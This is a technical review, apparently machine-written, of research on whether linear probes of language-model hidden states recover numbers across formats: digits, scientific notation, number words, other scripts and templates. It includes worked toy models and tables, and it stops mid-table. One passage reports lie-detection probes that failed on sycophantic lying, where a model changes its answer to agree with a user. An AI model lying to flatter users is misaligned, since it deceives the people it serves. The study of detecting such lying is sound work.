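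The evidence has three weaknesses. The 26 numbers have only four lengths, and digit count accounts for about 86 percent of the variance of their logarithms, so the effects of digit count and magnitude are hard to separate. The analysis also treats spelling as digit count alone and does not measure whether two numbers share digits. Finally, the percentages describe distances between hidden states, so they do not measure how much of a probe's R² comes from magnitude.

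Cacioli's control for units suggests that the arrangement may depend on format. Equal quantities in different units, such as 120 seconds and 2 minutes, had less similar hidden states than different quantities in the same unit. Cacioli also planned to compare digits with number words but didn't run that test.

### How much of the representation concerns size

In *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously*, Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues (2026) conclude, less favourably, that most of the variation in number embeddings is noise as far as numerical value is concerned. They tested embedding models from OpenAI, Google and Voyage AI, which turn a whole text into a single vector. For decimals between 0 and 1, a linear model recovered the values with an R² of at least 0.95, but the first principal component, the axis along which the vectors vary most, explained only 3 to 29 percent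 of their variance. Across all their datasets, which included negative numbers and large integers, it never explained more than 44 percent.

The probes' high R² is weaker evidence for a continuous code than it looks. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, a predictor that used only the first digit after the decimal point would reach an R² of 0.99. The low share of variance is also weaker evidence against such a code than it looks, because a vector has to represent other properties of a text, and a probe can read a direction accurately even if that direction accounts for little of the total variance. Both results are compatible with a usable code for size that makes up a small part of the representation.

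The results from Davies and colleagues don't directly contradict Cacioli's either. The team studied different models and measured variance along a single axis, while Cacioli measured distances across all dimensions.

### Spelling and size in the same representation

Some of the other variation probably comes from how the numerals are spelled. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six language models to rate the similarity of every pair of integers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with two measures of distance. One was based on the difference between the numbers' logarithms. The other was edit distance, the smallest number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one numeral into the other. For example, the edit distance between 100 and 200 is 1.

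Log distance alone explained about 61 percent of the variance in the ratings, and edit distance alone about 21 percent. Together they explained 73 percent, about 12 points more than log distance alone. Telling the models to treat the numbers as integers reduced the influence of edit distance but didn't remove it.

Marjieh and colleagues then trained two linear probes on the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B, one to predict the log distance between the two numbers in a prompt and the other to predict their edit distance. The log-distance probe's outputs had a correlation of 0.917 with log distance and 0.393 with edit distance. Some correlation with edit distance is expected, because numbers close in value often share digits. But the outputs also had a repeating pattern typical of edit distance, which suggests that the probe hadn't fully separated size from spelling.

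These probes were fitted on 9,500 pairs and tested on 250,000, so fitting too few examples exactly doesn't explain the score. But the test was not entirely new to the probes, because the training pairs came from only 1,000 integers and each integer occurred about 19 times on average.

Llama-3.1 has a single token for each of these integers, so its input doesn't show that 100 and 200 share two digits. The model must have learned this from the way the tokens appear in text. Restricting an experiment to single-token numbers therefore doesn't remove spelling from the hidden states. Older results also suggest that access to spelling makes numbers easier to decode. Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019) found in *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* that ELMo, which builds its word vectors from characters, captured numbers more precisely than BERT, which uses larger pieces of words.

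A mixture of size and spelling is a particular problem when the notation changes. Ignoring spaces, 580 is five edits away from 5.8 × 10^2, which has the same value, but only one edit away from 980.

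## Shared and format-specific directions

In the two-entry example for swapped probes, the entries were noiseless, so the training data gave no reason to prefer the shared entry over the format-specific one. When the entries are noisy, the training data do favour one of them, and it can be the format-specific entry, which doesn't transfer.

### A small model of failed transfer

Let m be log-magnitude, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A hypothetical hidden state has a shared coordinate, s, and one extra coordinate for each format. In every format, s equals m plus noise with variance 0.04. Format A's coordinate, f, equals m plus noise with variance 0.01 when the numeral is in format A, and is zero otherwise. The coordinates for formats B and C are defined in the same way, and all the noise terms are independent. The variances are arbitrary, so this example illustrates a mechanism and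 is not fitted to any language model.

A probe trained on format A predicts a·s + c·f. Its mean squared error combines the part of m that it misses with the noise that it lets in:

(1 − a − c)² + 0.04a² + 0.01c²

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each weight is zero, which gives 1 − a − c = 0.04a and 1 − a − c = 0.01c. So c = 4a, which makes a equal to 1/5.04, or 0.198, and c equal to 0.794. The error is 0.008. Since m has variance 1, R² is 0.992.

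In format B, f is zero and the prediction shrinks to 0.198s. The probe misses 0.802 of m, its squared error rises to 0.644, and R² falls to 0.36. But the predictions are still a scaled copy of s, so their squared correlation with m is 1/1.04, or 0.96. A probe that used s alone, with a weight of 0.96, would have an R² of 0.96 in every format. Least squares doesn't produce that probe because its R² on format A is 0.03 lower than the fitted probe's.

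The model's score of 0.36 happens to be close to the 0.34 that Yuchi and colleagues measured in one direction of their swap, but other variances would give very different scores. R² on format B would be 0.73 if the format-specific noise had a variance of 0.04, like the shared noise, and 0.05 if it had a variance of 0.001. When the format-specific coordinate is more precise, the probe uses the shared one less and transfers worse.

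*Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation* (Daumé, 2009) builds features with this structure to help text classifiers work in more than one domain. Each feature gets one general copy and one copy per domain, which is zero for text from any other domain. The word "the" is a determiner everywhere, so a classifier can put weight on its general copy. "Monitor" is more often a verb in the *Wall Street Journal* and a noun in reviews of computer hardware, so the classifier can put weight on its domain copies. A researcher who trains a number probe has no labels showing which coordinates are shared and which are format-specific, so they can't see which kind the probe relies on.

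### Why training on two formats doesn't settle the question

Training on formats A and B together does not improve the probe's score on format C. In each training format, only s and that format's own coordinate are active, and the best weights for them are the same as before. The joint probe therefore has weights of 0.198 on s and 0.794 on each of the two format-specific coordinates. It scores 0.992 on both A and B and 0.36 on C. Adding C to the training data would improve the score on C in the same way, but a fourth format would still score 0.36.

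| Probe | R² on A | R² on B | R² on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on A | 0.992 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Trained on A and B | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.36 |
| Uses s alone | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Trained on A and B, with s deleted from the model | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0 |

The last row shows that a probe can score well on mixed formats without a shared direction. Without s, the formats share no code and the joint probe adds two unrelated coordinates, yet it loses only 0.002 on the formats it was trained on. The score above 0.998 that Yuchi and colleagues got from a probe trained on both notations could therefore come from one shared direction, two separate ones, or a mixture. Telling these cases apart requires testing the probe on a format left out of training.

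They suggest that their score is much lower on scientific papers because numbers with different roles in a text may occupy different subspaces, which one linear probe isn't powerful enough to handle. Separate subspaces alone wouldn't lower the score, because a linear probe can add up their coordinates, as in the last row of the table. The explanation works if each subspace also carries unrelated information when a number has some other role. Suppose that s is missing and that each format's coordinate, instead of being zero in the other format, varies there as much as usual but is unrelated to m. The best joint probe then has an R² of only about 0.50 on both formats.

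Lie-detection probes have the same problem. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to separate true statements from false ones. Probes trained on one of five kinds of truth, such as definitions or facts about fictional worlds, worked well on the other four. They failed on sycophantic lying, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user. There, their AUROC was about 0.55, which means they ranked a random true example above a random false one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them.

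Ying and colleagues argue that failed transfer is no evidence against a general direction, since the training data may not have led the probe to it. They are right, and the small model is an example. They also take the joint probe's success as confirmation that general directions exist. This is true in the weak sense that a single direction separates true from false in every domain tested, but as they note, that direction could be a sum of domain-specific ones.

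Their evidence for domain-specific directions is more direct. They removed the general directions and some directions shared by several domains from the hidden states, then trained new probes on what remained. Each new probe was accurate on its own domain and close to chance on the others.

### When a ridge penalty helps

Least squares alone gives s the same weight however many formats are in the training data, but a ridge penalty can change this. With K formats and n examples of each, the small model's penalty is λ(a² + Kc²), because the probe has one shared weight and K format-specific ones. Dividing the ridge objective by the number of examples, nK, gives a penalty of λ/(nK) on a² and λ/n on c².

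These penalties affect the weights as if the noise variance of s rose from 0.04 to 0.04 + λ/(nK), and that of each format's own coordinate from 0.01 to 0.01 + λ/n. The probe gives s the larger weight when s has the lower resulting variance, which requires (λ/n)(1 − 1/K) to exceed 0.03. This can't happen with a single format. The table shows the effect of adding formats when λ/n is 0.1.

| Formats in training | Weight on s | Weight on each format's own coordinate | R² on trained formats | R² on a new format |
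|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.987 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.985 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.982 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.980 | 0.87 |

The score on trained formats hardly changes while the score on a new format improves a lot, so ordinary validation would not show the benefit. If n is fixed, the score on a new format levels off at about 0.90. If the total amount of data is fixed instead, each added format leaves fewer examples per format, λ/n keeps growing, and the probe ends up using s alone.

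A λ/n of 0.1 is a strong penalty in this small model. In Yuchi and colleagues' experiment, λ/n was only 0.000125 for each notation, which would barely change the small model's weights. But the coordinates of real hidden states don't all have a variance near 1, and ridge regression favours those with larger variance. It can therefore also favour format-specific directions over a shared one, if the hidden states vary less along the shared one.

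The result also depends on the form of the penalty. *Domain Adaptation for Neural Networks by Parameter Augmentation* (2016) writes Daumé's objective so that it penalizes the shared weights once for every domain. In the small model, that version would add the same extra noise to s as to the format-specific coordinates. Adding formats would then not help, and s would have the smaller weight at any λ.

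### Offset, scale and direction

R² alone can't show whether a probe fails on a new format because of its offset, its scale or its direction. Hydrologists have found this problem with an efficiency score that has the same formula. *Evaluating Catchment Models as Multiple Working Hypotheses* (2020) distorted a data series in different ways and found that a score of 0.80 could reflect a large bias, a medium error in variability or a small error in correlation. Forecasters separate the three kinds of error with the identity that links R² to squared correlation. The documentation of climpred, a software library for checking climate forecasts, attributes this identity to Murphy.

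For a number probe, a refit serves the same purpose. The researcher keeps the probe's weights, takes some numerals in the new format, and fits a straight line from the old predictions to the true log-magnitudes. The line has only two unknowns, so it needs far fewer examples than a new probe with 4,096 weights. Scoring the corrected predictions on other numerals in the new format gives a fair test. Refitting the intercept alone first, then the intercept and slope together, helps.

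The table applies this to three variants of the small model that start from almost the same R².

| What happens in the new format | R² at first | After refitting the intercept | After refitting intercept and slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset: s is 0.8 higher, and the probe uses s alone | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Scale: the probe trained on format A loses its coordinate f | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| Direction: s becomes 0.7m plus unrelated variation, and the probe uses s alone | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.47 |

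In the second row, the fitted slope is 4.85, which restores the spread that the predictions lost. In the third row, the unrelated variation has a variance of 0.55, which keeps the total variance of s unchanged. The refit improves the score slightly there because it shrinks unreliable predictions, but no line can recover the missing information. Applying the same procedure to the swapped probes of Yuchi and colleagues would show which failure caused their scores of 0.56 and 0.34.

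Medical statisticians update risk models in the same order. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a reporting guideline, describes resetting the intercept or multiplying all the coefficients by a common factor. If the predictors have different effects in the new population, researchers may have to re-estimate each coefficient separately. In *Development and external validation of an admission risk prediction model after treatment*, a study of hospital admission after psychosis treatment, refitting the intercept and slope on new patients moved the slope from 0.86 to the ideal value of 1. The model's ability to rank patients by risk did not change, and its C-statistic (the same measure as AUROC) stayed at 0.70.

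The sign of the fitted slope also matters, because a negative slope means the probe ranks inputs in reverse order in the new format. For example, Ying and colleagues trained one probe on prompts that told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and its AUROC on ordinary true and false statements was about 0.28, well below chance.

A good score after refitting shows that the probe's direction tracks something correlated with magnitude in both formats, though this could be a surface feature such as length. A bad score is even less conclusive about the language model. Refitting can locate the fault in a probe, but it can't rule out a shared code that the probe hardly used. Suppose that f, the coordinate for format A, varies as much as usual in format B instead of being zero, but has no relation to m there. The probe trained on A then has an R² of −0.28 on format B and a squared correlation of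 only 0.06, so refitting can't fix it. Yet s still tracks magnitude in both formats, and a probe that used s alone would score 0.96.

### Comparing two probes by their angle

Another common approach is to train one probe on each format and measure the angle between their weight vectors. A cosine near 1 means the probes point the same way, and a cosine near 0 means they are nearly perpendicular. This test gives the wrong answer in the small model. The format A probe has weights (0.198, 0.794, 0) on s and the two format-specific coordinates, and the format B probe has weights (0.198, 0, 0.794). Their cosine is 0.06, which would strongly suggest that the formats use separate codes.

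*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) recommends a cosine that weights each direction by how much the test data vary along it. For two linear probes, this equals the correlation between their predictions on the test data. In format B, the weighted cosine of the two probes is 0.98, because A's coordinate is zero there and so gets no weight.

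They tested how well each cosine predicted probe transfer between 24 classification datasets, grouped by subject. The weighted cosine predicted the transferred probe's AUROC with an R² above 0.93 for every model, layer and subject they tried, while the ordinary cosine's R² ranged from 0.06 to 0.72. However, these were all yes-or-no classifications, and AUROC depends only on the ranking of the examples. The weighted cosine also ignores offset and scale, which is why it can be 0.98 for a number probe whose R² is 0.36. Computing it also requires labelled data in the new format to train the second probe.

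### Similar arrangements in different subspaces

In *The Representational Geometry of Number* (February 2026), Hu, Niu and Varma looked for common structure across tasks without training a probe on one task and testing it on another. They put the numbers 1 to 9, as both digits and English words, into five sentences for each of a range of tasks, such as counting ("I have a total of 3 apples"), comparison, arithmetic, naming the next number and naming odd numbers. They studied BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Math, and their main results come from hidden states three quarters of the way through the layers.

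Three measures compare the tasks, all on numbers written as digits.

| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace overlap | Share of one task's variance that lies along the main axes of another | mostly under 0.2 |
| Canonical correlation | How well weighted sums of one task's main components match those of another | typically 0.80–0.90 |
| Procrustes disparity | Mismatch left after shifting, rotating and uniformly resizing one set of points to fit another | about 0.010, against 0.077–0.273 for shuffled numbers |

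The first two results are for Qwen2.5-Math, and the third is an average across all the models. Hu and colleagues conclude that each task has its own subspace but the numbers keep nearly the same arrangement across subspaces. If so, a probe trained on one task could fail on another because the direction has changed.

The low overlap doesn't rule out a shared direction. The same calculation for formats A and B in the small model gives an overlap of only 0.26, although s tracks magnitude in both. Hu and colleagues computed the overlap from individual sentences rather than from an average for each number, so some of the variance must come from the wording. Two tasks with different sentences could have a low overlap even if the model encoded numbers identically in both.

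An overlap of 0.2 is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Twenty random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions would capture less than 1 percent of the variance on average, so 0.2 is high compared with chance. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), a study of models that answer in two languages, uses a more informative baseline. It compares the overlap between two languages in one model with the overlap for a single language between two separately trained models.

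### What nine numbers can show

Canonical correlation analysis can make unrelated data look similar. It takes a weighted sum of each task's components, choosing the weights that make the two sums correlate most strongly. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Hu and colleagues average the resulting correlations. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018) points out that applying an invertible linear transformation to either set of vectors doesn't change the result. This is useful when two formats might store the same code in different coordinates, but it also gives the method a lot of freedom to find a match.

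If each side has k components and the n examples are paired at random, the average squared canonical correlation is k/(n − 1). With 45 examples (five sentences for each of nine digits), chance alone gives a typical correlation of about 0.48 for 10 components and about 0.67 for 20. With only one averaged vector per number, and so nine examples, eight components would give a perfect match between any two tasks. Hu and colleagues kept enough components to explain 95 percent of the variance on average, and they report no shuffled baseline for this measure. The 0.80–0.90 is probably above chance, but it is hard to tell by how much.

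Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that such inflation affects canonical correlation, Procrustes analysis and several related measures whenever there are many dimensions and few examples. They correct for it by shuffling the pairing many times, taking the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores as the new zero, and rescaling so that a perfect match remains 1. If the shuffled threshold for two number tasks were 0.70, an observed 0.85 would become 0.50. The correction can change conclusions, as when it lowered the correlation between Procrustes similarity and the language model's ability from 0.89 to 0.39 across pairs of vision and language models. They also note that shuffles need to keep grouped examples together, so a test on number tasks should move all five sentences for a digit as a unit.

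The Procrustes result is the strongest of the three because Hu and colleagues compared it with shuffled numbers. Nine points span at most eight dimensions, so in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions a rotation can orient them in any direction, and the fit depends only on the distances between them. If all nine points were equally far apart, any pairing would fit perfectly. The shuffled disparities of 0.077 to 0.273 show that the distances differ, and the actual disparity of 0.010 is clearly below that range.

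Magnitude may still explain less of the match than it seems to. The digit 3 is the same token in every task, so the model starts from the same vector. If later layers preserve part of that vector, the arrangements will agree across tasks whether or not the model uses a number's size. The nine numbers are all single digits, so they also don't test length, exponents or anything else that differs between 580 and 5.8 × 10^2. Plots of the hidden states show digits and words in separate regions with similar layouts, but none of the three measures compares "3" with "three".

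### Rotation and scale in a larger test

Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, avoid some of these difficulties by fitting an alignment on some arithmetic problems and testing it on others. They gave Gemma4-12B addition and subtraction problems with answers from 0 to 99, either as text or as images. For each of the four combinations of operation and format, they found a 22-dimensional subspace of the model's activations. When they replaced the values in that subspace with those from another problem, the model usually gave the other problem's answer.

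They then used the subspace from typed problems on pictures of problems, and the reverse. With the operation unchanged, the other format's subspace had on average 53.2 percent of the effect of the condition's own subspace. Using a fitted rotation to map the change in internal values from one subspace to the other raised this to 71.8 percent, and adding a single scale factor raised it to 91.4 percent. The factor from text to images was about 0.65, so the same numerical difference produces a smaller difference in the hidden states when the problem is a picture. Offsets don't affect these figures, because the method uses differences between hidden states.

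The results suggest that direction and scale both change between typed and pictured problems, while the relations between numbers stay largely the same. A rotation in 22 dimensions has 231 free parameters, but that flexibility is less of a concern here because the scores come from new problems and a random rotation failed. Scaling without rotation recovered only 0.6 percent, but this is weak evidence about scale because the axes of the two subspaces have no natural order and the test matched them arbitrarily.

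Juan and colleagues aligned a 13-dimensional part of each subspace that has no direct effect on the next digit, and used it to identify numbers left out of the fitting. They picked the right one of 20 candidates 75.5 percent of the time. As a control, they tried random subspaces of the same size, also chosen to have no direct effect on the next digit. These reached 38.3 percent, which shows how much a flexible alignment can achieve by itself. Guessing would give 5 percent, so comparing the result only with guessing would have greatly overstated what was special about the learned subspace.

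## From digits to number words and other scripts

Scientific notation writes 580 using the same 5 and 8, but "five hundred and eighty" shares no characters with "580". A probe that works on both digits and words therefore can't simply be recognising characters. The words keep the base-10 structure because they name the hundreds and tens separately. Probes trained on digits transfer only partly to words, and the results depend on the layer, the model family and what the probe predicts.

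### A probe for each digit

Most of the evidence comes from probes that predict single digits instead of log-magnitude. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2025) found that when Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. For example, if the right answer is 833, the model is more likely to write 823 or 633 than 834. A model that added noisy magnitudes would usually miss by a small amount, so they looked for a separate code for each digit.

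They trained a circular probe for each digit position. It arranges the ten digits evenly around a circle, like the hours on a clock face, with digit t at an angle of 36t degrees. The probe is a matrix P with two rows of weights, which turns a hidden state h into two coordinates. Training minimises

Σ ‖P h − (cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))‖²

where t is the true digit and the sum runs over the training numbers. To decode a digit, the function atan2 converts the two coordinates into an angle. Dividing the angle by 36 degrees and rounding gives the digit. The probe outputs below are invented, to show how the three probes would decode 580.

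| Digit of 580 | Target point | Probe output | Angle | Angle ÷ 36° | Decoded digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds: 5 | (−1, 0) | (−0.90, 0.10) | 174° | 4.8 | 5 |
| Tens: 8 | (0.31, −0.95) | (0.25, −0.80) | 287° | 8.0 | 8 |
| Units: 0 | (1, 0) | (0.70, −0.15) | 348° | 9.7 | 0 |

In the last row, 9.7 rounds to 10, which is the same point on the circle as 0.

These probes decode a digit only from its angle on a circle, which gives them an advantage on a new notation. If both coordinates shrink towards zero by the same factor, the decoded digit doesn't change, whereas a log-magnitude probe would lose much of its R². But a circle has no largest or smallest point, and 9 lies next to 0, so a successful digit probe is evidence that the model encodes digits, but not necessarily that it encodes size.

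Levy and Geva gave the models numbers up to 2,000 as bare digit strings and probed the hidden state at the last token. They trained the probe on 1,800 numbers, tested it on the other 200, and counted a prediction as correct only if every digit was right. Averaged over the layers from layer 3 onward, accuracy was 0.91 for Llama 3 8B and 0.92 for Mistral-7B, and it was perfect in Mistral's best layer. Llama 3 has a separate token for every number below 1,000, so many of the test numbers were tokens absent from the probe's training set.

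Accuracy was clearly highest in base 10. In most other bases it stayed below about 0.2, although base 5 did somewhat better. A probe that used a single circle with 2,000 positions, one per number, identified fewer than 1 percent of the numbers.

### From 47 to "forty-seven"

Levy and Geva then applied the Llama 3 probes, without retraining, to the words from "zero" to "fifty". Accuracy varied by layer and peaked at 68.6 percent (35 of 51 words) in layer 14. Random guessing within that range would get about one word right, so some of what the probes learned from digits carries over to words.

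The drop from 91 to 68.6 percent probably understates the loss, because the first figure is an average over layers and the second comes from the best layer. Choosing the best layer after seeing the results also inflates the score. If each of Llama 3 8B's 32 layers had a true accuracy of 55 percent and their errors were independent, the best would still score about 69 percent on 51 words by luck. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so the real inflation is probably smaller. Choosing the layer on held-out digit strings, or on half of the words and testing on the other half, would remove this inflation.

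The number words also cover only 0 to 50, so phrases such as "five hundred and eighty" remain untested. Even for digit strings, the overall accuracy is weak evidence about numbers this small, since only about five of the 200 test numbers would have been 50 or less. A fairer comparison would score the same probe at the same layer on 0 to 50 in both notations.

Twenty-seven of the 51 words are compounds such as "forty-seven", which name their two digits in order. A model that linked "forty" to a 4 in the tens place and "seven" to a 7 in the units place would get these words right without representing the size of 47. "Eleven" and "twelve" don't spell out their digits, so separate scores for the two kinds of word would help show whether the model relies on such links. Levy and Geva give only the overall accuracy.

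They also don't train a probe on number words, which would show how much there was to recover. If that probe also reached only 70 percent, the transfer would be nearly complete and the problem would lie in how the model handles words. This is a real possibility, at least for older models. *Probing for Multilingual Numerical Understanding in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Johnson, Mak and colleagues, 2020) trained probes on spelled-out numbers up to 1,000 in English, Japanese, Danish and French, using three small models, multilingual BERT, DistilBERT and XLM. The probes could usually tell a well-formed number such as "five hundred" from a jumble such as "two hundred three and fifty", but they mostly failed to tell which of two numbers was larger.

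Johnson and colleagues left out digits so that a model couldn't succeed by learning to match words to numerals. Their result therefore applies only to number words and doesn't show whether probes transfer between digits and words. The probes did at least as well on isolated number words as on the same words in sentences, so the surrounding text didn't make the task easier.

Transfer from words to digits might look quite different from transfer from digits to words, the direction Levy and Geva tested. Juan and colleagues found a similar asymmetry between typed and pictured arithmetic. On typed problems, subspaces learned from pictures had 57.7 percent of the effect of subspaces learned from typed problems. In the other direction, the figure was only 33.4 percent.

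### Last digits and Roman numerals

An earlier experiment got better transfer on an easier task. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) trained a linear probe on Pythia-1.4B to predict only a number's last digit. The probe used the output of the first layer's feed-forward network, which processes each token separately, and was trained on number tokens from 0 to 500.

Without retraining, the probe gave the right answer for 94 of 102 other tokens. The 102 tokens included number words from "one" to "nineteen", ordinals such as "third", Roman numerals, months (with "February" counting as 2) and days. The probe failed on January, December, three days of the week and the Roman numerals V, X and XV, but got every number word right.

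This 92 percent isn't directly comparable with Levy and Geva's 68.6 percent, because their probes had to get every digit right. If their errors on tens and units were independent, 83 percent accuracy on each digit would be enough for 68.6 percent on whole numbers.

Gould and colleagues also trained a linear map to split a token's representation into its place in a sequence and the sequence it belongs to. They trained the map on digits, number words, ordinals, letters, days and months, then applied it to the Roman numerals from I to XII, which they had left out of training. Combining the place of VII with the sequence of "one" produced "seven".

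The map failed only for the Roman numerals I, V and X, which are also single letters. Combining I with the sequence of "one" gave "nine", because I is the ninth letter of the alphabet. The test covers only twelve small numbers.

### Sums in worded questions

More recently, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied numbers that a model works out for itself. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, they trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B with addition prompts in digits, such as 6+8=. The probes placed the sum on a circle for each of several periods. With a period of 10, for example, 4 and 14 share a point.

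The researchers then applied these probes to questions such as "What month is six months after August?" At layer 18, they found the same circles as before, arranged by the sum of the two numbers, which is 6 + 8 = 14 in this example because August is the eighth month. The circles had periods of 2, 5 and 10, although months repeat every 12. Questions about weekdays and hours gave the same pattern. The model seems to add in base 10 first and then convert the sum to a month.

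These probes transfer to a very different format, since "August" isn't a number word. But they detect the result of a calculation, and they do so at the end of the question. A model could convert its inputs to a common code for addition without representing "six" and 6 alike when it first reads them. Feucht and colleagues, who studied a single model, could also use the probes to change its answers, but only by making the circles ten times larger than normal. They suggest that these features alone may not fully override the model's later computation.

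### Single neurons that respond to digits and words

Another way to compare notations is to follow individual neurons, the units of the feed-forward networks. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) did this in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* for 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model the sentence "The number is n" for n from 1 to 40, once in digits and once in words. A neuron's tuning curve is its activation across these 40 numbers.

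Some neurons respond steadily more or steadily less as numbers grow, while others have a bell-shaped response curve that peaks at a number in the middle. Wu, Zhao and Chen show that ranking neurons by their linear correlation with n misses the bell-shaped ones entirely. They fitted a quadratic curve instead and found bell-shaped neurons in every model. They selected these neurons by their response to digits, then correlated each neuron's response curve for digits with its curve for number words.

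| Family | Models | Mean correlation between digit and word curves |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 4 | 0.64–0.69 |
| Phi | 2 | 0.59 and 0.68 |
| Mistral | 2 | 0.60 and 0.70 |
| Gemma | 2 | 0.51 and 0.69 |
| Qwen | 7 | 0.01–0.64 |

Much of the agreement between the two notations isn't specific to neurons tuned to number, which weakens the evidence that these neurons respond to the number and not to its spelling. Their correlations were 0.59 to 0.70, but randomly chosen neurons in the Llama, Phi and Mistral models also had correlations of 0.30 to 0.51. A neuron that responded to how common a number is, for instance, would have similar curves in both notations, because small numbers are more common in text than large ones.

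The bell-shaped neurons have much higher correlations than random neurons in Phi, but only modestly higher ones in Ministral, one of the two Mistral models. The squared correlations, a rough measure of shared variance, are 35 to 49 percent for the bell-shaped neurons and 9 to 26 percent for the random ones. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B had a correlation of 0.96, which is far from typical.

Random neurons are also an imperfect baseline. The researchers chose the bell-shaped neurons for their smooth curves on digits, and many smooth curves with a peak in the middle resemble one another. Comparing one bell-shaped neuron's digit curve with another bell-shaped neuron's word curve would show how much of the correlation comes from this common shape.

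The differences between families are hard to explain. Size alone doesn't account for them, since the correlation was 0.55 in the smallest Qwen3 model, 0.01 in the 14-billion-parameter model and 0.36 in the 32-billion-parameter model. Qwen tokenizers split 17 into two digits while Llama 3 keeps it whole, which may make it harder for a Qwen neuron to respond to the whole number. The Qwen models also had no instruction tuning, while most of the others did, but that can't fully explain the differences because Phi-4 had none either and its correlation was 0.59.

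Even a high correlation wouldn't guarantee that a log-magnitude probe transfers, because correlation ignores differences in scale.

### Where digits and words meet

Similarity between whole hidden states also depends on the layer. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 3's hidden states for expressions such as "5+3" with those for English versions such as "five plus three". They subtracted the average cosine similarity of non-matching expressions from that of matching ones. The difference was high in the early and middle layers, then gradually fell to nearly zero. Levy and Geva's peak at layer 14 fits this pattern, which suggests that a digit probe from a late layer would work poorly on number words.

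The similarity of exact translations is weak evidence that models encode value because, as Wu, Yu and colleagues point out, models already give a digit and its English word similar vectors before the first layer. They find it more interesting that "5+3" was also closer to "two plus six", which has the same value, than to expressions with other values. But expressions with equal values often contain similar numbers. For example, "47+3" and "forty-four plus six" both start with a number in the forties. A stricter test would compare "5+3" with expressions that have similar numbers but a different value, such as "two plus five".

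They also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to a hidden state from an earlier layer to see which token that state makes most likely. When the model had to complete an equation such as 8=5+, the digit and the English word for the answer were about equally likely until around layer 25, after which the digit was much more likely. Late layers have to prepare the next token, which depends on the notation.

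Digits and number words may still share a structure despite their low similarity in late layers. In the plots by Hu and colleagues, they occupied separate regions but had similar layouts.

### Digits in other scripts

Writing a number in another script changes it less than spelling it out in words, because 580 keeps its three digits and their place values. In Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, it is ५८०. Models can still do much worse with such numerals. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B 336 arithmetic problems written in 20 other scripts. Average accuracy was about 66 to 87 percent lower than with ordinary digits. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

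The models mostly recognised the scripts and could translate the numerals into ordinary digits, but this was evidently not enough for them to calculate with the numerals reliably. The prompt that helped most included a table matching each foreign digit to its usual form.

Reddy and colleagues didn't probe hidden states, so it remains open whether a probe trained on numerals like 580 would work on numerals like ५८०. Anyone who tests this should report separate scores for numerals the model can translate and numerals it can't. When the model can't translate a numeral, the probe may fail only because the hidden states never contained the numeral's value.

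## From fixed templates to ordinary text

A probe can also fail when the numeral stays the same and only the text around it changes. The numeral 580 appears both in the template "320 + 580 =" and in a recipe that calls for 580 grams of flour, but its hidden state also depends on the text before it. Researchers train many number probes on fixed templates because they are easy to generate, so it matters whether these probes work on ordinary text.

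The most direct test is in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, which Michal Štefánik and colleagues first posted in October 2025 and published in July 2026. They found that probes transferred in only one direction, from natural text to arithmetic templates.

### A probe made of sine waves

The probe in this test picks one exact whole number from 0 to 999 instead of estimating log-magnitude. The models in the study have a single token for each of these numbers. Kadlčík and colleagues designed an earlier version for the vectors that enter a model's first layer. Štefánik and colleagues revised it and applied it to hidden states at every layer.

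The probe first multiplies the hidden state by a matrix of weights, which gives a list of features z₁, z₂ and so on, 100 of them by default. Each feature has its own sine wave with an amplitude a, a frequency f and a phase φ, all of which the probe learns. It then gives every candidate number n a score,

score(n) = Σ zⱼ aⱼ sin(φⱼ + fⱼ n)

where the sum runs over the features, and outputs the candidate with the highest score.

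Two waves with the same frequency, a quarter of a cycle apart, show how this can identify a number. Suppose the true number is x and the two features are sin(fx) and cos(fx). With amplitudes of 1, the pair adds sin(fx) sin(fn) + cos(fx) cos(fn) to the score, which equals cos(f(n − x)). This is largest when n equals x or is a whole number of cycles away from it. Waves with other periods break these ties. The table shows the scores for a hypothetical hidden state that encodes 580 with three such pairs.

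| Candidate | Period 10 | Period 100 | Period 1,000 | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 580 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 581 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.81 |
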